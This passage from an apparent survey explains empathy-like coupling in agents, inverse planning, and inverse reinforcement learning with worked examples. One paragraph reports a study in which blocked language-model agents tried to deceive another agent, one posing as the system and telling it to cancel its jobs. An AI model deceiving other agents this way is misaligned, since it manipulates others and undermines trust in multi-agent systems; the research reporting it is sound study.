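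Other random weights would scale the drive by other factors. If the factor was close to zero, the possessor would have almost no reason to help, which would fit the wide intervals for untrained decoders. In the food-sharing task, however, a random decoder might easily rank high and low energy in the wrong order. If this explanation is right, an untrained decoder would no longer help reliably once the partner's set point was not 0.

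### Knowing about a need without helping

In these experiments, knowing about a need didn't produce help, largely because of how they were designed. An uncoupled possessor's reward didn't depend on the partner's energy, and the partner couldn't return a favour. In the food-sharing task, a selfish possessor whose own energy is always high has no incentive to keep the partner alive, even though the episode ends when the partner fails. It has no drive left to reduce, so it loses no reward when the episode ends.

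*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) reproduced the result with a hand-written controller, which makes it easier to see what causes the helping. In the simpler of two tasks, the possessor has one piece of food and an energy of 0.55, while the partner has an energy of 0.20. The possessor eats the food if the weight on the partner's distress is below about 0.91, and passes it if the weight is higher. With a weight of 0.95, the partner's energy ends at 0.44 instead of 0.19, and the possessor's at 0.54 instead of 0.79.

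In Sanyal's other task, the possessor had to fetch the food and carry it along a corridor. Without coupling, direct access to the partner's energy made no difference. Coupled possessors helped, but they stopped when Sanyal replaced the partner's energy signal with an incorrect one, so coupling is of little use if the observer misreads the need. When living and moving used more energy, none of the tested coupling weights rescued the partner. Sanyal cautions that removing the coupling removed the only way the partner's state could affect the possessor's choices. So the result doesn't show that observation can never lead to help in a richer system.

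In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents weighted their partner's payoff by λ and their own by 1 − λ. Learning to predict the partner didn't make agents cooperate when λ was 0.

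A high λ also leaves an agent open to exploitation. Once λ is above 0.4, an agent that considers one round at a time will find cooperating the better choice whatever its partner does. A selfish partner can then take 5 points in every round and leave the agent with nothing. Albarracin and colleagues observed this kind of exploitation when one agent cared much more than the other. They also found that planning further ahead greatly increased cooperation with a partner that can reciprocate, unlike the one in the food-sharing task.

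Language models also respond to signs of need in other agents. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven settings and found that one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, showed more regard for another agent the more distress that agent expressed. When another agent wrote that it was struggling with a proof, Kimi K3 was the most likely to comfort or praise it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to offer practical help. Cassel and colleagues measured only behaviour that looks like concern, and note that something other than concern may have caused it. The experiments also don't test whether the models can infer a need accurately, because a message expressing distress doesn't measure the sender's internal state.

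### When the set points differ

An observer can read its partner's state perfectly and still be wrong about the partner's needs. In an invented variation on the grid task, drive is the squared distance between an agent's energy and its set point. The observer's set point is 0, and the partner's is 0.5. The partner's energy is 0.5, so it is at its set point. The decoder correctly returns 0.5, but the observer measures the distance from its own set point and calculates a drive of (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, when the partner's actual drive is (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0.

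| Partner's energy | Drive the observer calculates | Partner's actual drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With a coupling weight of 0.5, the observer adds 0.125 to its own drive in response to a need the partner doesn't have. The observer can give the partner energy but can't remove it, so it can reduce this added drive only by withholding food. At a loss of 0.003 per step, the partner's energy falls to 0 after about 167 steps. By then, the observer calculates that the partner needs nothing, but the partner's actual drive has risen to 0.25. If the observer could drain the partner's battery, it would have a reason to do that too.

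Training the decoder for longer wouldn't help, since its estimate was already correct. A stronger coupling would make things worse, because the observer would give more weight to the false need. Between 0 and 0.5, changes the observer treats as improvements harm the partner. Below 0, the observer's mistake matters less, because both agents' drives would fall if the partner ate.

Set points can also change. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) simulates two agents, one of which initially prefers a high body temperature and the other a low one. As they exchange symbols, their preferences gradually converge. An observer that has learnt its partner's set point may therefore have to learn it again.

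### What the partner takes, refuses and stops taking

Two bodies can differ in other ways that would mislead an observer. The cases below are invented.

| What differs | Example | What would correct the reading |
|---|---|---|
| The expression | The partner's amber light comes on at 60% charge, the observer's at 20% | With the light on, the partner passes a free dock |
| The capacity | The partner's battery is so large that 20% lasts all day | It turns down a charge and finishes its shift |
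| The kinds of need | The partner uses coolant, which the observer doesn't | It stops charging early and takes coolant |
| The effect of help | The dock's current overheats the partner's battery | It unplugs after a few seconds, though still low on charge |

Relieving one need can make another worse. The simulated agent in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) has to manage hunger, thirst and oxygen. Drinking restores a third of its thirst range, but it has to go underwater to drink. It loses two levels of oxygen per step underwater and regains only one per step on land. An observer that doesn't need oxygen might keep sending a thirsty partner back to the water until the partner suffocated.

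Two agents can use the same word while their bodies are in different states. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) simulated two agents whose internal signals responded differently to the same events. The agents still came to agree on categories of emotion by exchanging signs. Similarly, two machines might both report "low battery" at very different charge levels.

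An agent that controls its own expression, unlike the agents in Yoshida and Man's experiments, can also use it to mislead. In one of the settings Cassel and colleagues tested, an agent couldn't run its jobs unless another agent gave up places in a queue. When the other agent refused, the blocked agent sometimes tried to deceive it. One posed as the system, announced that the simulation was over, and told the other agent to cancel its jobs. The agents that received such messages mostly recognised the trick.

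The offers a partner accepts are often better evidence. In the invented example with a set point of 0.5, the observer could offer food in portions of 0.1. If the partner accepts a portion only when it would reduce its drive, it will accept when its energy is more than 0.05 below its set point. If it accepts a portion at 0.4 and refuses one at 0.5, its set point must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so these two offers are enough to rule out a set point of 0.

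This calculation assumes that the partner is free to refuse and that no other need interferes. A machine with an overheated motor might refuse a charge it could use, so the observer should offer again once the motor has cooled. The observer also can't learn anything about the painted-line carrier by making offers, because the carrier can't accept or refuse them.

An agent that accepts help may not need it yet, because agents can prepare for future needs. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which a signal warned animals of a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over several days, the injections lowered the animals' temperature less and less. When the signal came without the ethanol, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learnt to counteract the expected cooling. Similarly, a machine that charges beyond its usual level may be preparing for a long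 trip.

An agent can also be wrong about what it needs. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to estimate how much food will reduce their drive, and that this can lead them to overeat very tasty food. An agent's choices are therefore evidence of what it expects to reduce its drive, which may not be what makes it function better. The observer can check by helping the agent and watching whether it then functions better. If the machine in the corridor still moves slowly after a full charge, something other than its battery is slowing it down.

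## Inverting a model of planning

The observer misread the large-wheeled machine on the ramp because it used its own policy to explain the machine's route. If the observer knows about the wheels, it can instead calculate how difficult each route would be for such a machine, and work out how it would travel to each destination.

This method is inverse planning, which means inferring goals by asking which of them would have led a planner to the observed actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another's actions. An artificial observer can follow the same procedure:

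1. List the candidate goals and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, run a planner to find out how good every available action would be for an agent with that goal.
3. Turn these values into a probability for each action.
4. When the agent acts, update the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule, and repeat for the next action.

The second and third steps make up the behavioural model, and most of the work and most of the assumptions are in them.

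### Boltzmann-rational choice

If the observer assumed that agents always take the best action, one wrong turn would rule out the true goal for good. Observers therefore usually assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, so that better actions are likelier but not certain:

π(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_g(s, a′)), where the sum runs over every available action a′

Q_g(s, a) is the total reward the agent would get by taking action a in state s and then doing the best it can to reach goal g. The constant β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If one action is worth d more than another, the agent is exp(βd) times as likely to take it. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always takes the best action.

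In an invented example, a machine stands in a corridor, with point A three steps to its right and point B three steps to its left. Each step carries a penalty of 1, β is 1, and the observer initially thinks the two goals are equally likely.

If the goal is A, a step to the right leaves the machine two steps away, for a total cost of 3. A step to the left leaves it four steps away, for a total cost of 5. The probability of stepping right is therefore

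e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88

If the goal is B, the values swap and the probability of stepping right is 0.12. After one step to the right, the observer gives A a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 88 per cent. The second step has the same probabilities, so after two steps the probability of A is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 98 per cent.

The result depends heavily on β, which the observer has to assume or estimate:

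| β | A after one step right | A after two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 98% | 99.97% |

With β at 0.5, the observer needs two steps to become as confident as it would be after one step with β at 1. If the machine is more erratic than the observer assumes, the observer will be too sure of its answer.

If a third goal, C, is added six steps to the right, a step to the right brings the machine closer to both A and C, and a step to the left adds two steps to either trip. After two steps to the right, A and C each have a probability of 49.5 per cent, and B has about 1 per cent. A third step brings the machine to A, but A and C remain equally likely.

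The machine's next move helps distinguish A from C. Suppose it can also wait, with a penalty of 1 per turn unless it is at its goal. Allowing it to wait doesn't change any of the earlier results. If the machine carries on past A, the probability that its goal is C rises to 86 per cent, and after one more step to 98. If it waits at A, the probability that its goal is A rises to 76 per cent, and after a second turn of waiting to 91. Waiting is weaker evidence at first because a machine on its way to C might also pause for a turn.

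The observer could also break the tie with its prior. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) presents a system that infers goals from situations described in words. The system starts by assuming that agents are more likely to pursue goals that are close to them. With that prior, A would start with a lead over C that came entirely from the assumption, and the lead would stay exactly the same until the machine reached A.

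The formula also covers only unsystematic slips. An agent that makes the same mistake every time needs a different behavioural model.

### When the agent may be mistaken about the world

So far the machine has known where everything is. An agent that doesn't know may walk towards something that isn't there, and its route can still reveal what it wanted. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied this with a story about a hungry student. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, visit a campus with only two parking spots. As the student leaves his office, he sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

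People who watched this as a simple animation concluded that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least. They also concluded that he had expected the Mexican truck to be in the far spot, although it never appeared.

To reproduce this inference, Baker and colleagues gave the simulated student a belief, which is a probability for each thing the far spot might hold. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his belief by Bayes' rule, and makes a Boltzmann-rational choice based on the result. The observer considers many combinations of preferences and initial beliefs and calculates how probable the student's walk would be under each.

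The observer has to infer the student's preferences and beliefs together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the Korean truck is worth 60 to the student, and going round the building adds 10 steps, each of which subtracts 1, whichever truck he ends up at. If the Mexican truck is worth 100 to him, looking is worthwhile if he thinks the chance that it is there is above 25 per cent. If it is worth only 80, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. The observer therefore can't tell from the detour alone whether the student has a strong preference and a weak expectation, or a weaker preference and a strong expectation. With these numbers, the observer can rule out a student for whom the Mexican truck is worth less than 70, and one who is certain that it hasn't come.

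Sixteen participants rated the student's preferences and his initial belief in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, participants couldn't see three food carts and had to infer their locations from the path of someone who could. They knew which carts he preferred, but not which were open. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with their model and with three simpler models. The figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

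| Model | Preferences | Initial beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, no planning | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that treated walking as effortless did badly because a detour is evidence of a preference only if it takes effort. The movement cues, such as heading towards a truck, predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model, but needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

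The model's fit of 0.91 for preferences mostly reflects differences between types of scenario. There are seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "looks behind the building and comes back". People's preference ratings hardly varied within a type, and the model explained almost none of the variation there was.

Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which no combination of beliefs and preferences would have made the route efficient. Baker included such routes in a similar analysis in his 2012 thesis, where they accounted for most of the model's largest errors. The model's good fit therefore applies to people's judgements of agents that move sensibly, given what they believe.

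The warehouse robot can use the same method on a machine that drives past a free dock, looks behind a rack and comes back. The machine may have been looking for a dock it prefers, perhaps because it charges faster. The robot could then tell the machine where that dock is.

### Goals that concern another agent

Some goals can't be written as a place or an object, because they depend on what another agent wants. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, defined helping and hindering by giving one agent, j, a reward that includes the expected reward of another agent, i:

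R_j = ρ · E[R_i] − cost of j's action

If ρ is positive, j gains when i does well, so j helps i. If ρ is negative, j hinders i. ρ has the same role as the coupling weight in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiments, except that the observer infers ρ, whereas the experimenters set the coupling weight.

In an invented example, a forklift moves a pallet out of a cart's way. This lowers the forklift's utility by 3 and raises the cart's by 5, while doing nothing changes neither. With β = 1, a helpful forklift (ρ = 1) would move the pallet with probability 0.88, an indifferent one (ρ = 0) with probability 0.05, and a hostile one (ρ = −1) almost never. If the three types are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the forklift is helpful, given that it moved the pallet, is 95 per cent. If the pallet was also in the forklift's own way, so that moving it added 5 to the forklift's utility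 as well, an indifferent forklift would probably have moved it too, and the probability of helpfulness falls to 52 per cent.

The planner computes whether pushing, clearing a path or stepping aside would help in a particular situation, so neither the definition nor the observer needs a list of helpful movements.

To test this, Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults short animations of a large and a small agent in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of the two. The large one could push the small one around and, in half of the 24 scenarios, could move a boulder. At four points in each scenario, participants judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping the small agent or was hindering it, which gave 96 sets of judgements.

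Inverse planning correlated with the judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A model fitted to ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, reached only 0.67 and 0.66. But the cue model did slightly better for the flower and the tree, at 0.85 and 0.90 against 0.79 and 0.77 for inverse planning, so an observer may not need a planner if it only has to tell which object an agent is approaching. The cue model also transferred badly to new situations. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, the correlation was only 0.42.

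By the end of the animations, the goal that people judged most likely was also the most likely under the inverse planning model in 23 of the 24 scenarios. The two sometimes differed earlier on. In one scenario, the large agent pushed the small one a step towards the flower and then went to the tree. People took the push as a strong sign of helping, but the model gave it less weight because the small agent was nearly at the flower and a helper could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that the model's helper acts only if the other agent has some chance of succeeding, whereas people often help with attempts they expect to fail.

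An action can also reveal the relationship between two agents. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extended the method to pairs of people who act together, by adding a social cost to the physical one:

cost = effort + discomfort, where discomfort = risk · (1 − I)^γ

Risk measures how much an action, such as biting into the same burrito, exposes the two people to each other. I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly the discomfort falls as intimacy increases.

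Suppose, with invented numbers, that biting into the same burrito has a risk of 4, γ is 1, and fetching a knife takes 2 units of effort and carries no risk. For close friends (I = 0.9), the risk of sharing bites counts as 0.4, so they will probably share bites. For colleagues (I = 0.1), it counts as 3.6, so they will probably fetch the knife. If an observer thinks a pair are equally likely to be friends or colleagues and sees them sharing bites, the probability that they are friends rises to 83 per cent with β = 1. If the nearest knife is far enough away to take 5 units of effort, the same observation raises the probability only to 55 per cent, because colleagues might also prefer sharing bites to the long walk.

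Chen and colleagues found that people reason this way. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, people read short stories and inferred how much a pair wanted something, how close their relationship was, or how much effort the alternative would have taken. A language model listed what else the pair could have done and rated each option, and the inverse planning model used this to make the same inferences. Its correlations with people's average judgements were between 0.987 and 0.991. The model needed the discomfort term to infer relationships, and the desire and effort terms to explain why the same act meant less when the knife was far away. It also worked for other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret.

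These very high correlations are for averages across scenarios and participants, which hide a lot of individual disagreement. The food stories were also set in the United States, and norms about sharing food differ elsewhere. The model treats each pair as a single planner, so it cannot represent one person sharing reluctantly.

### From a list of goals to a space of reward functions

A machine heading for the dock may also prefer to avoid wet floors, and that preference can have any strength, so a list of goals can't cover every possibility. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) replaces the list with a space of possible reward functions and infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

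Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally and asked which reward functions would make its policy optimal. Write V(s) for the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The reward function is consistent with the policy if, in every state, the agent's chosen action leads to states at least as valuable as any other action would:

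Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every state s and action a

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this condition from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For example, a machine on a row of three squares might always move right and then stay at the right-hand end. A reward on the right-hand square alone meets the condition, but a reward on the middle square alone does not, because the machine would have gone back there. Equal rewards on the middle and right-hand squares also meet it, as does having no reward anywhere.

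Ng and Russell chose among the remaining reward functions by looking for the one that makes the agent's choices better than the alternatives by the widest margin. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the margins in this case add up to 3.8 for a reward on the right-hand square alone, 2.0 for equal rewards on two squares and 0 for no reward. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also preferred small, simple rewards. These preferences are reasonable, but the agent's behaviour doesn't support them.

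Bayesian IRL keeps all the reward functions and gives each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combine a prior over reward functions with the evidence from the agent's actions. In its usual form, the method uses the Boltzmann-rational formula for the evidence:

Pr(R | actions) ∝ Pr(R) · Π exp(β · Q_R(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_R(s, a′))

The product runs over the observed actions. Suppose a machine takes a dry route of five steps when a route of three steps leads through a puddle. The observer considers five penalties for the puddle, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gives each a probability of 20 per cent. With a penalty of 1 per step and β = 1, a single trip by the dry route changes these probabilities to 5, 11, 20, 29 and 35 per cent. After a second such trip, a penalty of 0 has a probability of 1 per cent and a penalty of 4 has 47 per cent. The corridor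 calculation is the special case in which the prior allows only two or three reward functions.

Maximum-entropy IRL assigns probabilities to whole routes instead of single actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered all the distributions over routes that match the observed behaviour on average, for instance in how much motorway the routes include. From these they chose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes the least beyond that match. When actions have predictable effects, the result is

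Pr(route) ∝ exp(total reward of the route)

The maximum-entropy formula differs from a model in which the agent chooses step by step. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch. An agent that makes a Boltzmann-rational choice at each fork takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route a probability of one third.

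Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum-entropy method to model how people drive. According to results reproduced in course slides from the University of Toronto, its predicted routes matched 78.8 per cent of the drivers' actual routes on average, compared with 77.3 per cent for a step-by-step version of Bayesian IRL and 72.4 per cent for predictions based on travel time alone. Learning what drivers care about improved the predictions much more than the choice between the two learning methods did. The method can also infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which is the problem the warehouse robot faces.

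### Why every goal needs a plan, and how to plan less

All of these methods must solve a planning problem for every candidate before they can score an action. That is easy in a corridor but not in a large building where machines can open doors, move objects and run out of charge. Each object that can change multiplies the number of states, and a standard method such as value iteration recalculates the value of every state repeatedly until the values settle.

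Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, reduced this cost by assuming that the observed agent doesn't plan everything in advance either. Their simulated agent plans as follows:

1. It draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it will examine. With the settings used in the main tests, the average is 38.
2. It searches from where it is, favouring states with a low total of the cost so far and the estimated distance to the goal.
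3. When the budget runs out, it adopts the partial plan that leads to the state it selected last.
4. It carries out this plan, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer runs this agent model forwards for many hypotheses at once, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. While a hypothesis's plan still covers the present, the observer only checks it against the agent's actions. It plans further only when that plan has run out. Hypotheses that match the observations gain weight, and the observer can copy them and drop the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the algorithm Sequential Inverse Plan Search.

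They compared it with Bayesian IRL in four simulated domains. In Taxi, a taxi takes a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems and can use each key only once. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker has one of 20 aims against a group of servers. The table gives the average computing time per step, and how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's actions.

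| Domain | Bounded planner: time | Bounded planner: correct | Bayesian IRL: time | Bayesian IRL: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 2.55 s | 67% | 0.16 s | 92% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 0.86 s | 74% | 154 s | 33% |
| Block Words | 4.15 s | 91% | 63.6 s | 56% |
| Intrusion Detection | 28.0 s | 87% | 1,069 s | 5% |

MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes the new method as 20 to 150 times faster than Bayesian IRL and 75 per cent accurate. In the paper itself, the method was about 15, 38 and 179 times faster in the three larger domains, but about 16 times slower in Taxi, which has only 125 states. Planning everything once takes less computation in a domain that small.

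In two of the domains, Bayesian IRL was no more accurate than guessing because its value iteration hadn't converged, so it had no usable plans to compare. This shows that full planning was too slow, but it doesn't show that the Boltzmann-rational assumption leads to worse inferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a version of Bayesian IRL that knew in advance which states the agent would visit. No real observer could have that information, but it allowed the planning to succeed. In the three larger domains, this version ranked the true goal first 80 to 100 per cent of the time at the same point, more often than the bounded planner did. After a quarter of the actions, the results were mixed. The bounded planner led by 74 to 44 per cent in Doors, Keys & Gems but trailed by 65 to 94 per cent in Intrusion Detection.

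All four domains had a fixed list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes this restriction by using observations to propose goals. If an agent playing Block Words puts the letter i on top of the letter n, the algorithm proposes "pink" as a possible goal and then tests it by inverse planning. The observer has to plan only for the goals it proposes, not for every word in the dictionary. It can still miss a goal if nothing it has seen so far leads it to propose that goal.

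### Failed attempts

A planner that doesn't look far ahead will sometimes get stuck, so a model of such a planner can recognise a goal that the agent fails to reach. In one of the mazes, the agent wants the blue gem, which lies behind more than one door. It picks up a key, walks past the door that leads to the red gem and opens the first door on the way to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and after opening the door it can no longer reach the blue gem. An agent with a complete plan for getting the blue gem would hardly ever do this, so an observer that assumes complete plans would count the mistake as evidence against that goal. Sequential Inverse Plan Search treats the mistake as evidence for the blue gem, because an agent that wanted it and stopped searching too soon would have opened that door.

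An invented example shows the size of the effect. A machine turns into an aisle that leads towards the dock but ends at a locked gate. A machine heading for the dock would turn in there with probability 0.02 if it had planned the whole route, and 0.80 if it had looked only a few metres ahead. A machine heading for the loading bay, which is in the other direction, would do so with probability 0.05. Before the turn, the two destinations are equally likely.

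If the observer considers only complete plans, it gives the dock a probability of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05), or 29 per cent. If it thinks the machine is as likely to look a few metres ahead as to plan the whole route, the probability of the turn given the dock is the average of 0.02 and 0.80, which is 0.41. The probability of the dock is then 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.05), or 89 per cent. This observer can open the gate or direct the machine to another aisle, whereas one that assumed complete plans would probably conclude that the machine wasn't going to the dock.

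The two models also differ in how they explain backtracking. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes a fresh random choice at every step, so it may undo its last step for no reason. In one maze, an agent picked up a key, went on, and then turned back for a second key that it needed for the blue gem. Even after this, the version of Bayesian IRL with advance information still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because random slips could explain the return. In the bounded model, the randomness is in the planning. An agent that turns back must have made a new plan that leads somewhere, in this case to the blue gem.

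People seem to interpret such behaviour in a similar way. Eight participants watched ten of these episodes, six of which involved poor or failed plans. Their average judgements correlated with the bounded planner's at 0.89 and with Bayesian IRL's at 0.51. The pilot study was small, and its episodes were chosen to show the kind of mistakes the model was built to explain. A more demanding test used the behaviour of five people who played the games themselves. The algorithm ranked their true goals first 79 per cent of the time in one domain and 73 per cent in the other, without being given information about how they planned.

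MIT CSAIL compares the ability to that of an 18-month-old in an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello. A man carrying a stack of books bangs them against the doors of a closed cabinet, and the child opens the doors for him. With the bounded planner, an observer can explain the man's mistake as a failure to think far enough ahead to realise that he would need a free hand. The planner would be less useful if he had planned correctly but his hands had slipped, or if he had wrongly believed that the cabinet was open. The first case needs a model of unreliable actions, such as the one Ullman and colleagues used for their small agent, and the second needs a model of false beliefs, like the one in the food-truck study.

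## Goals that fit the same behaviour, and observations that separate them

An observer with a poor model of how another agent plans can infer the wrong goal, as in the example of the locked gate. Even an observer that knows exactly how the machine turns a reward function into a policy, and has watched it long enough to know the probability of every action in every state, may be unable to tell which reward function the machine has, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same policy.

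A reward function is identifiable if the available observations could in principle single it out. The tie between points A and C in the corridor was temporary because the machine's behaviour at A separated them, but other ties remain no matter how long the observer watches.

### Constants and units

A reward function that gives the same reward for every step, whether zero or any other number, fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer that assumes only that the agent acts optimally can therefore never rule out a constant reward function, however many experiments it runs. They also prove that multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for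 four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the same rewards after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3.

Amin and Singh regard these differences as notational. They are more concerned about reward functions that all explain what an agent has done but would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than one that always chooses the best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent would choose at random if its reward function were constant, so a consistent preference is evidence against a constant reward. If its rewards differ between actions, doubling them would make it pick the better action more often. An observer can therefore infer the scale of the rewards if it knows β, the parameter for how strongly rewards influence the agent's choices. It can't do so without knowing β, because doubling the rewards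 and halving β gives the same policy.

Adding a constant to an agent's reward is sure to leave its behaviour unchanged only if the agent collects the constant whatever it does. Suppose a machine loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, where its task ends. If 2 points were added to each step before arrival, the machine would gain 1 point per step and have a reason never to arrive.

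### Moving reward from one step to another

A less obvious change moves reward between steps. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let the reward for a step depend on the next state, s′, as well as on s and a. The new reward function is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount rate, is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward. This change is called potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1999 paper in which Ng, Harada and Russell proved that it preserves the optimal policies.

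To see why, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The additions to its total reward are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the term −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens to every later potential. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does. For every action a in state s, therefore,

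Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount of value, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. In the Boltzmann-rational formula, the factor exp(−β · Φ(s)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the action probabilities don't change either.

In an invented example, a fuel-powered machine stands in a yard. It can drive straight to the gate or stop at a fuel pump on the way, and its task ends at the gate. The discount rate is 0.9. In the first reward function, fuel is only a means. The machine gets 4 for reaching the gate directly, 0 for reaching the pump, and 5 for reaching the gate with a full tank. Potentials of 2 for the yard, 10 for the pump and 0 for the gate turn this into a second reward function, in which reaching the pump is valuable in itself.

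| | Fuel as a means | Fuel as an end |
|---|---|---|
| Yard to gate | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 2 |
| Yard to pump | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Pump to gate | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −5 |
| Total for going directly | 4 | 2 |
| Total for going by the pump | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 7 + 0.9 × (−5) = 2.5 |

Both totals fall by 2, which is the potential of the yard. Going by the pump is still better by 0.5 under either reward function, so with β = 1 the machine stops there 62 per cent of the time in both cases. An observer could watch the machine for a year without learning whether it values fuel or the trip that fuel makes possible.

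*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains the size of this ambiguity by counting. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, a reward function for states and actions contains 400 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 undetermined, one for each state.

They prove this for agents that maximise their reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, which is a measure of how varied those choices are. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and assign any value v(s) you like to each state. Exactly one reward function then produces that policy and those values:

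R(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), where the sum runs over the possible next states

The observer can read π from the agent's behaviour, but the behaviour contains no information about v.

### Mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents. Cao and colleagues study maximum-entropy agents.

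Like potential shaping, S′-redistribution can change rewards without changing behaviour. It applies when an action has an uncertain result. If a push sends a crate left or right with equal probability, rewards of 2 for left and 0 for right have the same average as a reward of 1 for either, so an agent that maximises expected reward will act the same way under either set of rewards. Steps that can never happen can have any reward, because they don't affect the average.

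| Behaviour | Changes that leave it the same | What the observer can recover in the same world |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies from best to worst |
| Maximum-entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies from best to worst |
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | Which policies are optimal |

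Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy behaviour are therefore equally informative, and optimal behaviour is the least informative, because how often an agent makes a mistake indicates how much it loses by making it. If the machine in the yard skips the pump 38 per cent of the time and β is 1, the observer can calculate that skipping it loses 0.5. An optimal machine would always stop at the pump, whether skipping it lost 0.5 or 500.

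Even the last row of the table assumes that the observer sees every optimal action. If two routes are equally good and the agent always takes the same one, the observer can't tell that the other is just as good.

### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless until something changes. In the same yard, every remaining reward function gives the same prediction of what the machine will do, and the observer can use any of them to choose the best policy for it there.

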